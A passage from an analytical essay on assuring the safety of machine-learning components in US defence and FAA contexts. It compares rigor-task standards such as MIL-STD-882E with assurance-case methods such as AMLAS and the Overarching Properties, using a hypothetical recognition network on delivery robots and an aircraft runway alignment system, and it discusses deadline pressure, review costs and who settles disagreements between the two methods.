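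American programs have this difficulty when they tailor MIL-STD-882E. The reasoning behind its index 1 tasks, if reconstructed, would probably be that analysing the requirements finds missing safeguards, analysing the architecture and design finds single points of failure, analysing the code finds faults in cases nobody tested, and testing catches some of what the analyses missed. Any replacement for code analysis of the recognition network must therefore give grounds for believing that the network behaves acceptably on streets nobody photographed. An audit of the training images provides a little of this evidence, and a deliberate search for failures provides more. The audit and the code review still can't be measured in a common unit, but the buyer and the contractor would at least know what both are for. Researchers at York and QinetiQ earlier used arguments in this way to ask whether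 mathematical proof could be as convincing as the tests it replaced.

A careless reconstruction of a standard's argument is of little use. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, turned DO-178B into an assurance case by following its chapters. The resulting top-level claim was that the developers had taken the standard's considerations into account, which is a claim about compliance. A program could make the same mistake by arguing that its robots are safe because the level-of-rigor tasks are finished.

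Holloway and Graydon judged the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but found that nobody can assess the supporting arguments without details of a particular product. Outside reviewers raised no strong doubts that the reconstruction was faithful to DO-178C. Neither finding shows that the standard prevents accidents.

In a 2013 study, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared two ways to assure the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system: an assurance case and prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the two approaches complement each other, and that an argument explaining how the evidence supports safety is valuable even when developers follow a prescriptive standard. The researchers had helped to develop safety-case methods, and their study used one worked example and did not measure which approach produces safer brakes.

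### Pairing AMLAS with rigor tasks

The most direct proposal for learned components comes from the US Navy. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) pairs AMLAS, the six-stage York method, with level-of-rigor tasks for machine learning. Nagy, who wrote the fourteen tasks described earlier, is one of the presenters. The argument provides the reason each piece of evidence matters, and the level of rigor indicates how far to trust that evidence.

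Lange and colleagues expect the reader to be a commander deciding whether to use a learned model in a given operation, rather than the official who accepts risk before fielding. For example, a commander might want to send robots to a town where it is snowing, when their safety argument covers a different town in moderate rain. The commander's staff would ask whether the new streets fall within the range of the training data, how they differ, whether another argument allows for the difference, and whether some extra data could resolve the question. They would then ask whether the developers had worked with enough rigor for this mission, and whether additional steps or monitoring could compensate for any shortfall.

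Lange and colleagues also ask "Does weak rigor undermine any AMLAS argumentation?" and leave the question open. One can answer it claim by claim for the robots. The table uses the claims from the robots' argument and Nagy's task numbers.

| Claim | Tasks that support it | What the argument loses without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong delivery is acceptably unlikely | 2 and 3 (why a network, why so little supervision), 13 (hazards) | Assurance that nobody overlooked a hazard or a simpler design |
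| 2. The tag stops 99 wrong matches in 100 | None of the fourteen; the standard's ordinary tasks for the lock | A hundredfold reduction in wrong deliveries |
| 4. One error in 20,000 strangers is low enough | 4 (conditions in the field), in part | Support for the target that every later test uses |
| 5. The training data are good enough | 5, 6 and 7 | An explanation of which people the network has seldom seen |
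| 6. The developers chose a suitable model | 11, 12 and 14 | Any check on the developers' judgement |
| 7. The network works on new people | 8 (sealed test data), 10 (counts of each error) | The measured error rate |
| 8. It works as well on the robot | 9, for a dead infrared sensor | Evidence that laboratory results carry over |

Claim 3, the error rate per delivery, follows from the claims below it.

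Skipping some tasks matters far more than skipping others. Task 8 requires the developers to seal the 60,000 test photographs. Suppose they skip it, and the network turns out to have trained on 54,000 of the photographs. Only 6,000 strangers were new to the network, so an error-free result supports a limit of 3/6,000, or one in 2,000 per stranger. In the robots' argument, that limit allows one wrong delivery in 10,000, ten times the target. If the developers instead skip task 6, which measures how many training images contain the important attributes, the test result under Claim 7 still holds. The program loses some ability to explain and predict failures, but the figure for wrong deliveries does not change.

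MIL-STD-882E gives both omissions the same High rating at index 1. With the argument, an official could tell them apart and spend the remaining money on sealing a new set of photographs.

The table also shows gaps that a completed task list would not. None of the fourteen tasks specifically requires the calculation behind the limit of one in 20,000, a test on the robot's own camera and computer, or a check on whether the recipient's brother tends to stand next to him. A program at Nagy's confidence level 2 may also skip the code stage, and with it most checks on the training data. The argument would show that Claim 5 had lost most of its evidence as a result, but a task list would not.

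A rigor level is a poor measure of confidence by itself because it records the work developers did, not what they found. A network that made 40 errors on 60,000 strangers may have been through the same tasks as one that made none. A reviewer also cannot use "level 2" in a calculation of wrong deliveries. Combining required tasks with an argument works better if the reviewer treats rigor as a minimum, doubting any claim whose tasks are unfinished but not accepting a claim just because they are finished.

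The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems, and a later version includes a top-level mapping to the objectives in AMLAS, the York method. A contractor working from one can see roughly what it would need to do under the other.

### A single argument for the Pentagon

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes using one argument to cover more than safety. For every system, the argument starts from the claim that the system will do what people intend within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones, write an assurance plan, gather evidence over repeated rounds of assessment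 and improvement, and seek acceptance of the assurance case. After fielding, they must keep the case valid by watching for changes in the data and reassessing the system at intervals and after major changes.

Kapusta and colleagues take their definitions of hazard and mishap from MIL-STD-882E but broaden the list of harms to include damage to society and to the mission. A robot that never unlocks its package causes no mishap under the military standard, but it fails its mission every time. Under the broader list, the developers would have to defend in their argument a limit on how often the robots fail to recognize a recipient, as well as on how often they unlock for a stranger.

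They also want to end the separation between reviews. In their example, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each office approves its own area, but neither considers that someone could hold up a pattern that makes the vision network misread the scene. A single argument would have a place for a claim about this attack, and existing documents such as hazard analyses could serve as evidence in it.

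The framework's weakness is that it does not prescribe methods, roles or acceptable levels of risk in advance. Developers set the criteria and protocols by which others will judge the system, though they should seek guidance from their own organisation. The definitions are also a problem. "Assurance" means the grounds for confidence, but a system counts as "assured" once the relevant people are confident enough and have accepted the case. By that test the Nimrod was assured in 2005, because the relevant people were confident. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use needs more detail, and a list of minimum tasks for each degree of danger would supply some of it.

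### Overarching Properties

The work on DO-178C led the FAA towards a different combination. Holloway and Graydon concluded that regulators could probably replace the objectives with a set based on assurance cases, and their reconstruction contributed to the first draft of the Overarching Properties, three properties that an approvable product must have:

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
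- Correctness: the product does what that definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Researchers at General Electric's successor companies wrote the report, which the FAA published without adopting it as policy. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A flight management system compares the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. The researchers assume the highest assurance level, A, which is two levels above the limit that the ARP6983 committee set for its own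 process standard.

Their hybrid method lets engineers use existing standards such as DO-178C for the conventional hardware and software, and argue for the three properties only where a learned component makes those standards inadequate. A filter in front of each network blocks inputs unlike the training data. Development and final checking use separate data, much as in AMLAS and Nagy's task 8.

Innocuity is the difficult property to show, because nobody can trace each part of a network to the requirement it serves. Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to identify every way the component could fail and to address each failure with a requirement on the component or on whatever receives its output. They count a wrong answer to an ordinary but unfamiliar image as a failure, even if the network is working as designed. In the runway system, for example, the flight management system must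 announce a fault when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The robots' radio tag serves a similar purpose. The researchers admit that it is hard to prove that engineers have found every failure.

Their example shows how a reviewer could use such an argument. The model was trained on simulated images of a small Cessna on one runway, each reduced to 128 pixels. Its average squared error, summed over the two outputs, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night. If the three networks are copies of this model, darkness could mislead all of them in the same way, and a rule based on disagreement between them would not detect it. The simulated camera was on the right wing, whereas the proposed design also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The requirement that the network compute the aircraft's angle sets no limit on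 the error. A reviewer could raise the possible shared failure in darkness under Innocuity and the other two points under Intent.

Paul and colleagues expect each product to have a plan for showing that the premises hold, but they do not prescribe the methods. The plan should be as detailed as the certification plans that developers now write for conventional software, and suited to the level of danger. The tasks therefore reappear in the plan, where a regulator can examine them.

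### Under a deadline

American programs now face strong pressure to field AI quickly. Congress and the Pentagon's leaders issued new directions within a month of each other, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) compares them from the viewpoint of a Navy officer who works in engineering. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. Courtney quotes his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth's memorandum calls for a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute, and for the latest commercial models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of their public release. According to Courtney, approval to run new software on a service's networks routinely takes three to six months or longer.

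By contrast, the defence authorisation act signed on 18 December 2025 requires a policy on the security of AI systems within 180 days. It also requires a team to assess AI models, and the team's framework must include performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney expects that framework in June 2027, too late for the projects that Hegseth has already started.

The new board could probably waive the software tasks in MIL-STD-882E, because they are not set by statute. Courtney discusses the board in connection with network approvals and gives no example of a waived safety task. If the robots' program drops the index 1 tasks while the standard still applies, it must record a High risk, and a senior official must sign for it. But if the board waives the standard itself, no rule requires the program to record the missing work as a risk.

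When a program is under pressure, unfinished tasks on a list are thus fairly easy to see, provided the list is kept. But signing off on unfinished tasks may become routine, or the contractor may do them superficially. Photographing 60,000 strangers in 30 days requires 2,000 new people a day, and a program in a hurry may decide that "safety testing" never required that many.

A failure in an argument can be harder to notice. Suppose that by the deadline, the robots' testers have tested photographs of only 3,000 strangers and found no errors. An honest team would report that a limit of one error in 1,000 strangers allows one wrong delivery in 5,000, and the official could accept or refuse that risk.

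A less careful team could change one assumption and state that the robot will examine only one stranger per delivery, because it will meet the recipient in a quiet street. Then 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000, which is the original target. The test results are the same and the arithmetic is valid. A reviewer who receives only the final version sees a complete argument with a plausible assumption, and cannot tell that the team adopted it after running short of photographs.

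Using the two methods together can protect against this. Before testing begins, the program could settle the claims, the assumptions and the evidence that each task must produce, including the number of strangers. If the team later reduced 20 strangers to one, it would have to record the change, the reason and the date. The program could still change its plan when it learned something, but the official could see when it did so. Medical researchers register their trial plans in advance for much the same reason.

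The 2025 framework would give little protection without such a record. Kapusta and colleagues ask developers to set out the evidence and review methods early, but they also expect the plan to change and tell developers to keep iterating until someone accepts the case. Iteration improves a system when each round fixes a fault, but it can also wear down a reviewer or give the team time to find wording that passes.

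The FAA does not need the runway system, so it loses little by rejecting an inadequate argument. No notation can provide this independence. The Pentagon, by contrast, buys the robots, operates them and judges their safety, and a reviewer who rejects an argument may report to the person who set the deadline.

### Costs

Reviewers are the scarcest resource, because anyone who judges the combined case for the robots must understand hazard analysis, statistics and how networks are trained, and must have time to follow the reasoning as well as check that the documents exist. Courtney proposes a joint board to certify AI models across the services. He notes that it would need staff from each service's testing community and that training people would temporarily reduce the workforce. He acknowledges the lack of a cost estimate as a limitation. He suggests matching the effort to the danger, with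 a 72-hour automated check for office software, a 15-day review for tools such as maintenance prediction, and a full assurance case for targeting and autonomous weapons, the group that would include the robots.

The services also repeat one another's work. Courtney describes how the Navy could adapt an Air Force system that predicts engine maintenance without having to read the Air Force's assurance case. Each service decides for itself which statistics and sample sizes are sufficient. A shared list of minimum tasks would help, because the second service could at least rely on the first to have sealed its test data.

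Adding an argument to a task list can easily double the paperwork. Kapusta and colleagues complain that separate reviews already make developers rerun tests and write several slightly different reports of the same results. Nagy's plan has five documents, and AMLAS has eighteen activities, each with its own records. A sensible program would keep one log of the training data and cite it under both task 7 and Claim 5.

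Writing down the reasons also takes a lot of work. Holloway and Graydon's project began with an agreement in September 2012 and ended with a 191-page report in January 2018, although it also covered a companion standard for software tools and produced teaching material. One group could do this once for MIL-STD-882E, and every program could then reuse the result. But the DO-178C committee's experience suggests that the group's members would argue fiercely over the reasons, and that some would prefer a list of tasks that everyone can accept.

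It is also unclear who decides when the task list and the argument disagree. Suppose the robots' contractor has finished every task, but a reviewer finds that the brother often stands beside the recipient, which shows that the assumption under Claim 1 is false. No task is missing, so the engineers would have to raise the risk rating on their own judgement, and the contractor could reply that it had done everything in the contract. Or suppose the contractor skips code analysis and argues convincingly that a search for failures reveals more about the network. The risk rating is still High unless the buyer has already approved the substitution.

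Lange and colleagues would have commanders consult both the argument and the rigor level, but they do not say which prevails. Paul and colleagues avoid most of the conflict by giving each component one method. The network's argument still relies on requirements that another team must verify in the flight management system. If that team later relaxes the rule about disagreeing estimates, the argument for the network fails even though the network has not changed.

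A program could let either method block approval, which would catch more dangerous systems but also reject more adequate ones. If each method misses 30% of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 10% of adequate ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss 9% and wrongly reject 19%. The 9% figure is too low if the same engineers read the same test report for both methods, because they will probably overlook the same problems both times.

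Before work on the robots starts, the contract could name the person who settles such disputes. The natural choice is the official who would have to accept the risk at the higher of the two ratings, advised by a reviewer who does not report to the program manager. That official would see both the reviewer's objection about the brother and the contractor's completed task list, and would have to give a written reason for overruling either one.
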